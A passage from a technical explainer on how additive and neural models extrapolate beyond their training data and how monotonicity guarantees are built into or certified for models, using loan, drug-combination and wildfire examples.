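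The single-drug data are enough to predict the response to both drugs together. Among untreated patients, the one at the 84th percentile has ε = 1 and a response of 2.7, the same as the median patient on the first drug. A dose of that drug therefore moves a patient as far along the curve as one unit of ε, and so does a dose of the second drug. So the median patient on both drugs should respond like the 84th-percentile patient on one drug, whose response is 7.4.

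This reasoning works only if the response always rises or always falls with ε, so that percentiles can be matched with values of ε. The interaction part as a whole must meet this condition. Each interaction curve must also involve at least two features, and no two curves may involve the same set of features. Šola and colleagues prove that, under these and some further conditions, single-feature data determine the full distribution of responses for every combination of observed doses. The same data would not be enough if the noise came after the curve.

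DExtrI has to learn the spread of responses as well as the average, so it trains a network T to minimize

E[ |Y − T(x, ε)| − ½ |T(x, ε) − T(x, ε′)| ]

where ε and ε′ are two independent draws. The first term rewards simulated responses that lie close to the real ones. The second rewards variety among the simulated responses, and the two balance when the simulated distribution matches the real one. The networks that Šola and colleagues use in practice don't enforce all the conditions of the proof, and they usually include only one interaction curve.

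The weak point is the assumption about where the noise comes from. Putting ε inside the curve is reasonable if responses vary because patients differ in sensitivity. But if the variation comes from imprecise laboratory instruments, the spread may be the same at every dose, in which case we can't use it to infer anything about how two drugs interact.

Šola and colleagues compared DExtrI with other methods, including additive models built from neural networks, on artificial data, drug-combination screens and the tuning of model settings. They report that DExtrI generalized successfully to unseen combinations. But allowing for interactions could make predictions worse if the real interactions are weak or differ in form from those DExtrI assumes. They found that adding more interaction curves rarely helped much, but note that it is hard to tell from single-feature data alone whether the number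 of curves matters, and that held-out test data are a better guide. To get such data, a laboratory would have to test at least some of the drugs in pairs.

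## What does an additive model say beyond the range of its data?

The guarantees for new combinations hold only if each feature value has already appeared in the data, so they don't cover loans of 80,000 from a bank that has never lent more than 50,000. Past loans don't constrain f₂, the shape function for loan size, above 50,000, because changing that part of the curve wouldn't change any past applicant's score. The curve's shape there comes from the fitting method.

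If true risk is additive, like the model, and an applicant's income and job history are within the usual range, the new error comes entirely from f₂(80,000) and is the same for everyone who wants that amount. The bank can still rank these applicants against each other, because f₂(80,000) cancels when the bank subtracts one score from another, but it can't tell from their scores whether any of them should get the loan.

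### What splines, trees and networks do by default

Many GAMs use splines, which are curves made of short polynomial pieces, usually cubic, joined smoothly. The software needs a rule for extending the curve beyond the last piece. *Univariate spline with extrapolation*, an example in the documentation of the Python package generalized-additive-models, fits 64 noisy points from a sine curve between −3 and 3 and extends the fit under four settings. The spline can continue its last piece, follow a straight line, stay constant or repeat itself.

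It is easy to work out what the first three settings would give if the fit were perfect up to 3. The sine there has a value of 0.141, a slope of −0.990, a second derivative of −0.141 and a third derivative of 0.990. At a distance d past the edge, the extensions are

constant: 0.141
linear: 0.141 − 0.990d
continued cubic: 0.141 − 0.990d − 0.141d²/2 + 0.990d³/6

| Setting | At 3 | At 4.5 | At 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
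| Constant | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Linear | 0.14 | −1.34 | −2.83 |
| Continued cubic | 0.14 | −0.95 | 0.99 |
| True sine | 0.14 | −0.98 | −0.28 |

The three curves are identical between −3 and 3, so they fit the data equally well by any measure. At 4.5, the continued cubic is almost exactly right and the constant is the worst of the three. At 6, the constant is the closest, and the straight line has reached −2.83, although a sine never goes below −1. Repeating the curve every 6 units, the length of the observed range, would give an even closer value at 6, about 0. But the sine takes 6.28 units to complete a cycle, so the data cover less than one cycle and provide no evidence that the curve repeats.

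Shape functions are also commonly built from boosted trees, which make them constant beyond the range of the data. Each tree splits loans at thresholds, such as 48,000, and it can only learn thresholds that separate loans in the data. Every loan above the highest threshold falls on the same side of every split, so a loan of 80,000 gets the same contribution as one of 50,000.

In a neural additive model, each shape function is a small network that receives one feature. Such networks often use ReLU units, which output max(0, z). With one layer of these units, the shape function is

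f(x) = c + Σₖ aₖ max(0, wₖx + bₖ)

Each unit bends the curve at one point, x = −bₖ/wₖ. Past the last bend the curve is a straight line, whose slope is the sum of aₖwₖ over the units with positive wₖ. This alone doesn't reveal where the line starts, because the last bend could be far from the data. In a theorem from 2021, Xu, Zhang and colleagues, in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that trained networks straighten out quickly. If x moves away from the origin in a direction v, so that x = tv, then

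f(x + hv) − f(x) → βᵥh

and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks, whose training is mathematically simpler, but experiments with ordinary networks led to the same conclusion. A shape function of one feature therefore ends in two straight lines, one on each side. If the true relationship is also a straight line, and the data include both positive and negative values, Xu and colleagues prove that the network learns it everywhere.

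For curved relationships, the final slope can depend heavily on details of training. *Engression* trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the second pollutant's values. The networks had three to nine layers, with ten random starts for each size. They all fitted the training data well, but above the training range their predictions spread across the whole plot, and those of the deeper networks spread more widely.

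### Reading the curve past the last data point

A GAM's curve is part of the model, so it still has perfect fidelity at 80,000. If f₂ is flat above 50,000, the bank knows exactly how the model will treat larger loans. But the curve gives no evidence about whether larger loans are riskier, so its accuracy there is unknown.

A reader can easily confuse the two because the plotted line looks the same on both sides of 50,000 unless someone marks where the data end. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, note that models of fire risk and of insurance losses based on climate often hold their predictions constant above the largest training observation. Such a model gives a day hotter than any on record the same risk as the hottest recorded day. A plot of its temperature curve would show this, and a forester could object before anyone relied on the forecast. This is an advantage over a model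 nobody can read, but it depends on the forester knowing something about fires that isn't in the data.

A GAM used as a post hoc explanation of another model can also lose fidelity. Suppose an analyst approximates a boosted-tree model with splines that continue in a straight line beyond the data. The two models may agree on every loan up to 50,000 and diverge above that because they extrapolate differently. The analyst can detect this by running the tree model on a loan of 80,000 and comparing its prediction with the GAM's.

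### What confidence bands measure

Software usually draws a confidence band around each shape function. The band describes how much the fitted curve would vary if the analyst collected a new sample of the same kind and fitted it in the same way. For a linear extension, the estimate at a distance d past the edge is v + sd, where v is the fitted value at the edge and s the fitted slope. Its variance is

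Var(v) + 2d Cov(v, s) + d² Var(s)

so the band eventually widens with distance, as a reader would hope. For a constant extension, the variance is Var(v) at every distance, and the band is as narrow at 6 as it is at 3.

Both bands shrink as the sample grows. With unlimited data from the sine curve between −3 and 3, the band at 6 would narrow to 0.14 under the constant setting, −2.83 under the linear one and 0.99 under the continued cubic. None of these bands would contain the true value, −0.28.

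*Engression* distinguishes this sampling uncertainty from extrapolation uncertainty, which comes from not observing part of the range. For a given class of functions, extrapolation uncertainty at a distance δ is

U(δ) = the largest possible |f(x) − g(x)|

where f and g agree everywhere on the observed range and x is at most δ outside it. For straight lines it is zero, and for functions known only to be increasing it is infinite. More data from the same range can't reduce it, because the definition already assumes perfect knowledge of that range.

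Analysts sometimes retrain a model many times and use the differences between the copies' predictions as a measure of uncertainty. This would have given a useful warning about the air-pollution networks, whose predictions differed widely outside the training range. It would work badly for boosted trees, because every copy would be flat outside that range and the copies would differ only in height.

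### Equally accurate models within the range

A band drawn around one model also leaves out other models that fit about as well. As the previous section showed for income and home value, correlated features let two additive models make similar predictions with different curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give an example in which the features aren't just correlated, because one is almost a function of another. They generated data from the equation

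Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

where X₅ was X₃² plus a small random error. A curve in X₃ can therefore do nearly all the work of a curve in X₅. They trained neural additive models on different sets of features and measured the typical error on test data:

| Features | Test error (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.528 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.539 |

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, so no model could do much better than any of these. The second model uses the features in the equation, but the third attributes the same effect to X₃, which isn't in the equation. The two have nearly the same test error.

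Some methods penalize overlap between the curves so that repeated training gives a more stable answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that stability doesn't make the answer right. If two features are identical, the penalty pushes the model to use one of them, but the choice is arbitrary. The researchers think a single stable model may be enough for automating decisions, where people mainly need predictable behavior. For learning about the data, they recommend showing experts several good models.

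The disagreement would grow outside the range. In the training data X₃ never exceeds 1. Suppose X₃ rises to 2 and X₅ to 4. If each network continues in a straight line with the slope it should have learned at the edge of the range, the model based on X₅ predicts 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 for this part of the outcome, and the model based on X₃ predicts 1 + 6 × 1 = 7. The equation gives 4³ = 64.

### Noise that reaches past the edge

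Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review methods that try to improve on these defaults. These methods all need an extra assumption about the region without data. Physical laws can provide one. In weather forecasting, researchers have found that physical models generalize better to record-breaking events than models learned from data. Most banks and hospitals have no such laws, so statisticians have looked for weaker assumptions.

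The drug-interaction method in the previous section took from *Engression* the idea that random variation enters before the curve g applies. The original method, engression, uses this idea to extend a single curve beyond the data:

Y = g(X + η)

Suppose Y is the bank's loss on a loan, and η reflects how much riskier a borrower is than the loan size suggests. A borrower with a loan of 50,000 and η = 10,000 then costs the bank as much as a typical borrower with a loan of 60,000, so the existing records contain some information about larger loans.

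The bank can find η by comparing percentiles. If the 90th percentile of losses on loans of 30,000 equals the median loss on loans of 40,000, then a borrower at the 90th percentile has η = 10,000. If η has the same distribution at every loan size, the 90th percentile of losses on loans of 50,000 equals the median loss on loans of 60,000.

The paper proves that, with unlimited data, engression recovers g exactly up to

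x_max + η_max

where x_max is the largest observed value and η_max the largest possible noise. More noise therefore allows longer extrapolation. The proof assumes that g is smooth and curved, that the noise is symmetric, and that g always rises or always falls, at least within η_max of the edge. The sine falls between 1.57 and 4.71, so η_max could be at most 1.43 in that example. Engression could then recover the curve up to about 4.4, but not at 6. In the air-pollution experiment, engression used the same network designs as ordinary regression. It predicted well for some distance above the training range before its predictions began to diverge moderately.

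Engression fails if the noise enters after the curve. Suppose the truth is x + x² plus a small measurement error, and the data contain only x = 1 and x = 2, where the average outcomes are 2 and 6. The outcomes are equally spread out at both points. If the noise had entered before the curve, a steeper slope would have spread the outcomes more, so equal spread would imply a constant slope. Engression therefore fits the straight line 4x − 2. At x = 4 the line gives 14, but the true average is 20.

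The paper regards a straight line as a useful fallback, since ordinary regression could fit any of infinitely many quadratics through the same two points. But the straight line is still wrong, and more data would only narrow the method's uncertainty around it. An analyst can partly check the assumption by testing whether the percentile curves are the same horizontal distance apart throughout the observed range. Only new data could show whether they remain so outside that range.

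### Slopes no steeper than before

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, give upper and lower limits for the curve instead of a single prediction. They assume that its derivatives of some order q are no more extreme outside the observed region than inside it. With q = 1, this means that the curve never rises or falls faster than it has already been seen to do. If the observed slopes lie between m and M, then for any observed point x₀ and any x above it,

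f(x₀) + m(x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + M(x − x₀)

Every observed x₀ gives a lower and an upper bound, and the method keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. For larger q, it uses more terms of the Taylor series and bounds only the last one. Lipschitz intervals also depend on a limit on steepness, but the analyst has to supply it.

In the sine example, the observed slopes lie between −0.99 and 1, so the first-order limits at 6 are −2.83 and 3.14. This interval contains the true value and all three spline extensions, with the linear one exactly on the lower limit. Unlike a confidence band, the interval would stay wide no matter how much more data we collected from the same range. The second-order limits are −7.33 and 1.67, so under both assumptions the value lies between −2.83 and 1.67.

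Pfister and Bühlmann prove that every function that matches the observed curve and satisfies the assumption stays within the limits, and that the limits can't be tightened without assuming more. Inside the observed region the upper and lower limits coincide, so the method changes nothing there.

The guarantee fails once the derivative of order q goes outside the range it had in the observed region. Even the sine breaks the first-order assumption slightly, because its slope reaches −1 at 3.14, just past the edge. The failure is clearer for x² observed between 0 and 1, where the slope never exceeds 2. The first-order upper limit at 3 is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but the true value is 9. Second-order limits would be exactly right, because the second derivative of x² is always 2. No order works for exponential growth, since every derivative keeps increasing. Choosing q therefore means making an assumption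 about the curve outside the observed region, which data from inside that region can't confirm.

### A simpler relationship among extreme values

Progression, the method proposed by Buriticá and Engelke, changes the scale on which the analyst looks at the data. It replaces each value of the feature and the outcome with a measure of how rare it is. For values above the median, the measure is

x* = −ln(2 × the share of values above x)

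so each tenfold increase in rarity adds about 2.3. If the outcome always rises with the feature and there is no noise, then x* and y* are equal, however curved the original relationship, because a one-in-a-thousand feature value always produces a one-in-a-thousand outcome. With noise, the method assumes that for large x* the relationship is still nearly linear:

median of Y* ≈ ax* + b(x*)^β

where a lies between −1 and 1, and β is at least 0 and less than 1.

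To get back to the original units, the analyst needs to know how rare values are that nobody has seen. Extreme value theory supplies an approximation. Above a high threshold u, most common distributions follow

P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

where σ sets the scale and γ determines how quickly large values become rare. The analyst estimates both from the largest observations.

For example, suppose that X exceeds x with probability 1/x and that Y = X². An analyst with data for X up to a few hundred wants to predict Y at x = 10,000, which X exceeds with probability 1 in 10,000. Y should exceed the predicted value with the same probability. Since Y exceeds y with probability 1/√y, the prediction is 100 million, which equals 10,000². The analyst only has to fit the tails of X and Y, not the curve relating them beyond the data.

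Buriticá and Engelke prove that the relative error of this method vanishes as the sample grows and the threshold rises, up to an extrapolation limit that depends on the tails. Inputs rarer than the threshold by any fixed factor, such as 100, are always within the limit, and some distributions have no limit. The guarantee covers only relative error, so the absolute error can still be large, such as 1 million for a 1% error on a prediction of 100 million.

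Unlike engression, progression can work when noise is added to the curve's output, but it is not guaranteed to work if the noise has a much heavier tail than the signal. The largest outcomes then come mostly from noise, so a one-in-10,000 outcome no longer indicates the typical response to a one-in-10,000 input.

The bank's new loans fall outside the theorem for another reason. The theorem assumes that neither variable has an upper limit, so larger values would eventually appear if the analyst kept sampling. In the terms used earlier, progression goes beyond the sample but stays inside the support. A flood larger than any on record fits this assumption, but a loan of 80,000 doesn't if the bank has always refused to lend more than 50,000, because no number of past applications would have produced one.

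### Extreme values in a GAM

To handle several features, Buriticá and Engelke combine progression with an additive model, fitting each shape function in turn to what the others leave unexplained. In *Extrapolation of extreme covariates in generalized additive regression using extreme-value theory* (July 2026), Carcaiso, Engelke and colleagues propose a way to build such a tail directly into a GAM. An ordinary GAM covers the bulk of each feature's values, and a model based on extreme value theory takes over at high values, with no jump where the two meet. With a change of scale and a suitable link function, the outcome in the tail depends linearly on the features.

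The method also handles yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a large fire occurs. Carcaiso and colleagues treat these as the visible result of a hidden continuous variable and apply the same tail model to that variable. They applied the method to European wildfires from 2008 to 2023, using weather and other environmental conditions to model where large fires occurred and how large they grew. They wanted to explore how the method could improve predictions, especially in extreme conditions.

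Where fire models often use a flat line, this uses a tail whose assumptions an analyst can state and partly test, for example by hiding the most extreme days on record and trying to predict them. Climate projections are harder, because extreme values occur at different rates in a changed climate and conditions may be more severe than anything between 2008 and 2023. A forecast for those conditions depends on the relationship in the tail staying the same as the climate changes.

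## What does a monotonicity guarantee cover?

Every method in the previous section had to assume something about the curve beyond the data to estimate the risk of an 80,000 loan. A bank can sometimes prove a weaker statement about its own model without any such assumption, such as that requesting a larger loan never lowers an applicant's risk score. This property is called monotonicity, and a proof of it can cover loans that nobody has requested.

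A function f is monotone in feature i if raising that feature, with all the others held fixed, never lowers the output:

xᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ implies f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, x_d) ≤ f(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, x_d)

If f is smooth, this means its slope in xᵢ is never negative. For a feature that should lower the score, such as income, the second inequality is reversed. Most models only need to be monotone in some features. A bank may have a firm view about how income and loan size should affect the score, but none about age.

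A function f is monotone in several features together if raising one or more of them never lowers the output. Raising two features at once gives the same result as raising one and then the other, so f only needs to be monotone in each feature separately, at every setting of the other features. A plot of one feature shows only one such setting. For example, if f = x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂, the plots for x₁ and x₂ starting from (0,0) both rise, but f(1,1) is −1, which is lower than f(0,0) = 0. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, found a real case in a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of people arrested in Florida, to predict who would commit another crime. For one person, the predicted risk rose with each of four measures of criminal record when plotted alone, but lowering several of them together could raise the prediction.

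In an additive model, a plot of a feature's shape function is enough to check whether the model is monotone in that feature over the plotted range, because the model is monotone in the feature exactly when that function never falls.

### Bounds on inputs nobody has tested

Suppose f is monotone in two features, and we know only that f(2,3) = 10 and f(5,6) = 20.

| New input | Compared with (2,3) | Compared with (5,6) | What follows |
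|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | higher in both | lower in both | f is between 10 and 20 |
| (7,8) | higher in both | higher in both | f is at least 20 |
| (1,9) | lower in one, higher in the other | lower in one, higher in the other | nothing |

The input (7,8) is like the loan of 80,000. Monotonicity rules out a score below 20, but the score could stay at 20 or rise to a million. The input (1,9) could have any score, because it is lower than each known input in one feature and higher in the other.

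Unlike the density-ratio bounds, these bounds don't depend on how common an input was in training. They also cover many inputs at once. An analyst who can run the model could compute f(4,4) directly, but the known values at (2,3) and (5,6) limit the output on every input in the box between them. If a model has 100 yes-or-no features and is monotone in all of them, running it on two inputs, all zeros and all ones, gives its exact lowest and highest output.

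Bounds from past cases become rare as the number of features grows. If two applicants differ at random in d independent features, the chance that one is higher in every feature is 2/2ᵈ, which is 50% for two features and about 0.2% for ten. For a past case to give a bound, any features without a monotonicity constraint must also match exactly. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection to isotonic regression, a classical method that depends on ranking the training examples this way.

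The same reasoning applies to real-world systems that are monotone. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use it to check whether a system such as a road network can reach an unsafe state. If more cars now never mean fewer cars later, and adding cars never makes an unsafe state safe, then checks at the boundaries of finitely many boxes of states can cover every state inside them. Alavi and colleagues certified simulated systems with up to 13,659 variables this way. However, they assume that the system is monotone, based on knowledge of its physics or structure, and the certificate is guaranteed to hold only if that assumption is true.

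### Building monotonicity in

The most direct way to get a monotone network is to choose a form that can't be anything else. Take a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ σ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

Here σ is the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum. By the chain rule, the slope in feature i is

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σₖ aₖ σ′(wₖ·x + bₖ) wₖᵢ

If σ never decreases, σ′ is never negative. If the weights aₖ and wₖᵢ are also nonnegative, every term is a product of three nonnegative numbers, so the slope can't be negative. The input appears only inside σ′, so the guarantee holds for a loan of 80,000 as well as one of 30,000. First-layer weights on unconstrained features can have either sign. In deeper networks, each layer preserves the order of its inputs, so the whole network does too.

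A monotonicity guarantee limits which functions a network can learn. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that with non-negative weights and ReLU units, the slope can only increase, so the network can't learn a risk that climbs quickly and then levels off. Units with a limited output, such as sigmoids, allow any increasing shape, but they are harder to train and put a ceiling on the network's output, so it can't continue a rising trend.

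Sartor and colleagues get around both limits by splitting each weight into a positive part w⁺ and a negative part w⁻. In one version of their layer, a unit computes

σ(w⁺x + b) − σ(w⁻x + b)

As x rises, the first term can't fall and the second term, which the unit subtracts, can't rise, so the result can't fall. This holds for any weights, so ordinary training works without constraining them. Four such layers are provably enough to approximate any monotone function, even with ReLU units.

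Min-max networks instead arrange increasing linear functions in groups, take the smallest value in each group, and output the largest of those values. Because none of the functions falls when an input rises, the smallest value in each group doesn't fall either, and neither does the output.

A lattice stores an output for each corner of a grid and interpolates between those outputs. In the earlier loan example with an interaction, the corner scores were 1, 3, 4 and 8. A large loan adds 2 for applicants in established jobs and 4 for those in new jobs, and between those two cases the slope with respect to loan size is a weighted average of 2 and 4. So if every step between neighboring corners is upward, the slope inside the grid cell can't be negative. But with d features, a single cell has 2ᵈ corners, more than a million for 20 features, so practical versions combine many small lattices.

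A more recent design builds networks from spline curves. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) forces each curve to rise by making every spline coefficient equal to the previous one plus exp(ω). Since exp(ω) is always positive, training cannot break the constraint. The paper defines its networks for inputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so a bank whose data stop at 50,000 would still have to choose a scale that keeps 80,000 within that range.

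The accuracy of these methods is similar on standard tests. Sartor and colleagues report the following accuracy on COMPAS:

| Monotone model | Test accuracy on COMPAS |
|---|---|
| Min-max network | 67.8% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% |
| Boosted trees with constraints | 68.5% |
| Network of Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% |

Krasnov and colleagues' network reached 69.6% on the same dataset, but no method was best on every dataset. On the heart disease dataset, a smoothed min-max network scored 91.3% and theirs scored 89.6%.

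When the true relationship is monotone, the constraint can make a model much more accurate. Krasnov and colleagues trained networks on artificial data generated from increasing polynomials. With six inputs, the unconstrained version of their network had a median squared error of about 16,000 on test data, while the monotone version had 0.05. The test inputs came from the same range as the training inputs, so the experiment shows less overfitting between data points but doesn't test the model outside that range.

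Banks often use boosted trees with monotonicity constraints, which limit how each tree may split the data and what value each branch may return. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained trees on five credit datasets using three software libraries. Constraints reduced AUC by about 0 to 2.9%. The loss was usually below 0.2% on large datasets and highest, at around 2–3%, on smaller ones with many constrained features. Only one of the five datasets had test loans more recent than the training loans, so the comparison mostly measures the loss in AUC on familiar kinds of borrower.

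### Penalizing violations at sampled points

A developer who doesn't want to restrict the network's form can add a penalty during training. Liu and colleagues use

R(f) = E[ Σᵢ max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)² ]

where the sum covers the features that should be monotone. The penalty is zero wherever the slope is positive and grows with the size of any negative slope. It is cheap and works with any network, but training can only calculate it at sampled points.

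A zero penalty at the sampled points doesn't guarantee that the function is monotone between them. For example, if f(x) = x + sin(2πx) is sampled at whole numbers, the slope at each point is about 7.3 and the outputs are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the function looks monotone. But halfway between neighboring whole numbers, the slope is about −5.3, so the function is decreasing there.

Where a monotonicity penalty works also depends on which points it is applied to. Sartor and colleagues note that developers usually apply penalties to examples from the dataset, so the constraint tends to hold in-distribution and may fail outside it. Liu and colleagues instead drew 1,024 new points at each training step, spread evenly over a box of possible inputs. This penalizes violations in regions without data, but it can't prove that none remain.

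For each training example, Sivaraman and colleagues used a solver to look for a violation, meaning a change in a monotone feature that moved the prediction the wrong way. In networks trained the ordinary way, up to half of the examples in a fuel-economy dataset had a violation, and the share reached 98% on other datasets. They then added the examples the solver found to the training data and retrained the networks. This removed 62% of the violations on test data on average and lowered the prediction error on both of their regression datasets. But some violations usually remained, so retraining alone is not enough for a bank that needs a guarantee.

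### Certifying a trained network

Liu and colleagues prove that a trained network is monotone by searching for its lowest slope in a box of inputs, such as all incomes from 0 to 500,000 and all loans from 0 to 200,000. If that slope is at least zero, the network is monotone throughout the box.

This search is possible because a ReLU unit is either on, with a slope of 1, or off, with a slope of 0. For a network with one hidden layer, the problem is

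minimize Σₖ zₖ aₖ wₖᵢ over all x in the box, where zₖ = 1 if unit k is on at x and 0 if it is off

This is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimization problem with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The solver has to consider only patterns of on and off that some input can produce. For example, let

f(x) = 3 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1)

The second unit has a negative weight, and the slope would be −2 if that unit were on alone. This never happens, because it switches on only when x exceeds 1, where the first unit is already on. The slope is therefore always 0, 3 or 1. A method that requires non-negative weights would exclude this network, but the solver can certify it. In one certified network, Liu and colleagues found that about 43% of the paths from monotone features to the output had a negative product of weights.

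The method alternates between training a network and checking that it is monotone. If the network fails the check, the method multiplies the penalty by ten and trains it again. The check took less than 4 seconds for 100 hidden units on a computer with 48 cores, but exact solutions become impractical with around 1,000 on-off variables. A solver that runs out of time can still give a lower limit on the slope, which proves the network is monotone if the limit isn't negative. For deeper networks, the method requires each pair of layers to be monotone and checks the pairs one at a time. This is easier, but it would reject a monotone network whose separate parts aren't monotone. The resulting networks were 68.8% accurate on COMPAS, better than the min-max and lattice networks they were compared with, but later designs with built-in monotonicity have overtaken them.

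The analyst chooses the box of inputs that the certificate covers, and the box can extend well beyond the data. A certificate for loans up to 200,000 covers a loan of 80,000. Unlike a built-in guarantee, it doesn't cover a loan of 200,001, and it applies to only one set of weights, so the bank needs a new certificate if it retrains the network.

Checking a general network for monotonicity is hard in principle. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that it is as hard as certifying robustness, a property that limits how far small input changes can move the output, and that it is harder still for networks with sigmoid units. This explains why existing checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or can't settle every case.

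Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, propose a method for smooth networks called LipVor. It starts from the slope at a single point and uses a limit L on how fast the slope can change. Suppose the slope is 0.5, and it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. At a distance r, the slope is then at least

0.5 − 2r

This stays above zero as long as r is less than 0.25, so one check certifies every input within 0.25 of the point. In general, the certified radius is the slope divided by L.

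LipVor keeps checking points until the certified balls cover the whole region or it finds a point where the slope is too low. To test for gaps, it assigns every input to the nearest checked point. If each point's ball reaches past the farthest input assigned to it, there are no gaps. Otherwise, LipVor checks another point in an uncovered area. A region where the model is exactly flat can't be certified, because a slope of zero gives a ball of radius zero.

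The number of points grows very quickly with the number of features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and every ball has a radius of 0.25. Dividing the region's volume by a ball's volume gives a lower bound of 6 points for two features, 411,000 for ten and 40 trillion for twenty.

Polo-Molina and colleagues tried LipVor on two small problems. In the first, a network predicted the temperature along a rod whose ends grew steadily hotter, so the temperature should always rise with time. They trained the network on noisy measurements, with a penalty for violations. Their estimate of L was 17.58, so a slope of 0.5 would certify a radius of only 0.03. LipVor found a violation after 22 steps and had certified 66.2% of the region after 700. After they retrained the network with penalties at the violations, LipVor certified it everywhere in 581 steps, and the network's average test error fell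 slightly. In the second problem, a network rated job candidates from four test scores, and LipVor certified it in 423 steps.

More recent tools also report how much of a box they have certified. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) studies federated models, which several parties train together without pooling their data. One of its two checkers extends the approach of Liu and colleagues to networks of any depth. The other splits the box into smaller ones until it can bound the slope in each, then reports the shares of the volume it has proved monotone and non-monotone. Neither checker needs data. Certification is still difficult for ordinary networks with only two layers of 32 to 64 units, because almost every unit can be on or off somewhere in the box. The paper leaves open whether longer runs or tighter bounds would certify networks trained with penalties.

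A certified share of the volume is also different from a share of applicants. If a model is certified on 99% of the volume of a box, all of next year's applicants could still fall in the other 1%.

### Correcting predictions as they are made

Sivaraman and colleagues also found a way to use a network that isn't monotone. They leave the network alone and correct each prediction with an upper envelope:

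f_upper(x) = the highest f(x′) over all x′ that are no higher than x in the monotone features and equal to x in the rest

Suppose a network predicts house prices, in thousands, from the number of rooms:

| Rooms | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 200 | 180 | 170 | 230 |
| Upper envelope | 200 | 200 | 200 | 230 |
| Lower envelope | 170 | 170 | 170 | 230 |

The upper envelope takes the highest prediction from a set that only grows as the number of rooms increases, so it can't fall. The lower envelope takes the lowest prediction among houses with at least as many rooms. With several monotone features, the search has to vary all of them together, because correcting each one separately doesn't guarantee a monotone result.

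The guarantee covers every input in a chosen box, for any ReLU network. The solver has to run for each prediction, which took a few seconds on the fuel-economy data and longer for larger networks. This is still much faster than searching the whole box for the worst monotonicity violation for a single feature, which took about 48 minutes. The corrections had little effect on accuracy. With three monotone features, the squared error rose from 9.33 to 9.63, but also retraining the network on violations lowered it to 8.81.

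The corrected model (the envelope) is a different function from the original network. The claim "more rooms never lower the price" holds for the envelope but not for the original network, so anyone explaining the model's behavior has to specify which of the two they are describing.

| Method | Inputs the guarantee covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Built in | Every input for which the model is defined | Restricts the form of the model |
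| Penalty | None | A little extra training time |
| Mixed-integer certificate | A chosen box | Solver time, which grows steeply with the number of units |
| LipVor | The part of a bounded region covered by checked points | Number of points, which grows exponentially with the number of features |
| Envelope | A chosen box | A solver run for every prediction |

### True of the score, false of the world

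All of these guarantees concern the model's output. Suppose a bank certifies that a higher stated income never raises an applicant's risk score. Among its past applicants, higher earners did default less. But if most people who claim to earn two million are lying, their true risk is high, and the model still has to score them as no riskier than otherwise identical applicants who claim 200,000. The certificate then describes the score accurately but is a poor guide to how risky borrowers are. Even if the bank later collected data on these applicants, the model couldn't learn that they are riskier without violating the guarantee.

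A study of mortgages shows a guarantee surviving a change that accuracy did not. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, built features that summarize a borrower's history, such as past balances and missed payments. One keeps a fading total of past exposure, and another keeps the highest level so far:

eₜ = α eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ), with α between 0 and 1
mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ))

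If g₁ and g₂ never decrease, raising any past exposure can't lower e or m. So if the score never decreases as e or m increases, raising any past exposure can't lower the score either, and this holds for every possible history.

Tan trained the models on loans from a boom and tested them on loans from a crisis, when the default rate differed by a factor of about seven. The score remained monotone by construction, but the learned features no longer reliably improved accuracy, and whether they helped or hurt depended on the random seed used in training. They became useful again when two public economic indicators controlled how the features weighed past exposure. In a repeat test on loans from the mortgage company Freddie Mac, this weighting raised AUC by 0.006 to 0.013. Adding the same indicators as ordinary inputs made the predictions worse.

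The guarantee also covers a change in one feature only with all the others held fixed. Someone with a higher income may also ask for a larger loan, and the certificate doesn't establish which change affects the score more. The guarantee can also fail if the model's inputs depend on each other. For example, a score might rise with the change in a borrower's balance since last month. Raising last month's balance makes that change smaller, so the score falls, even though it is monotone in the change itself. Tan therefore excludes such trends and requires every step from the raw history to the final score to be monotone.

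### Monotonicity as a rule of fairness

Some institutions want a model to be monotone regardless of the data. Tan describes the requirement in regulated credit scoring as a commitment that a model, however accurate, must satisfy for every input. Polo-Molina and colleagues point to European rules that require banks' internal credit models to give plausible and intuitive estimates. A model that penalized applicants for a better credit history would be hard to defend.

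*Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) proposes using monotonicity to enforce two ethical rules: a model should not penalize people for good attributes, and it should favor the less fortunate when all else is equal. The rules are "deontological" in that they govern how a model treats individuals, rather than the overall results for groups.

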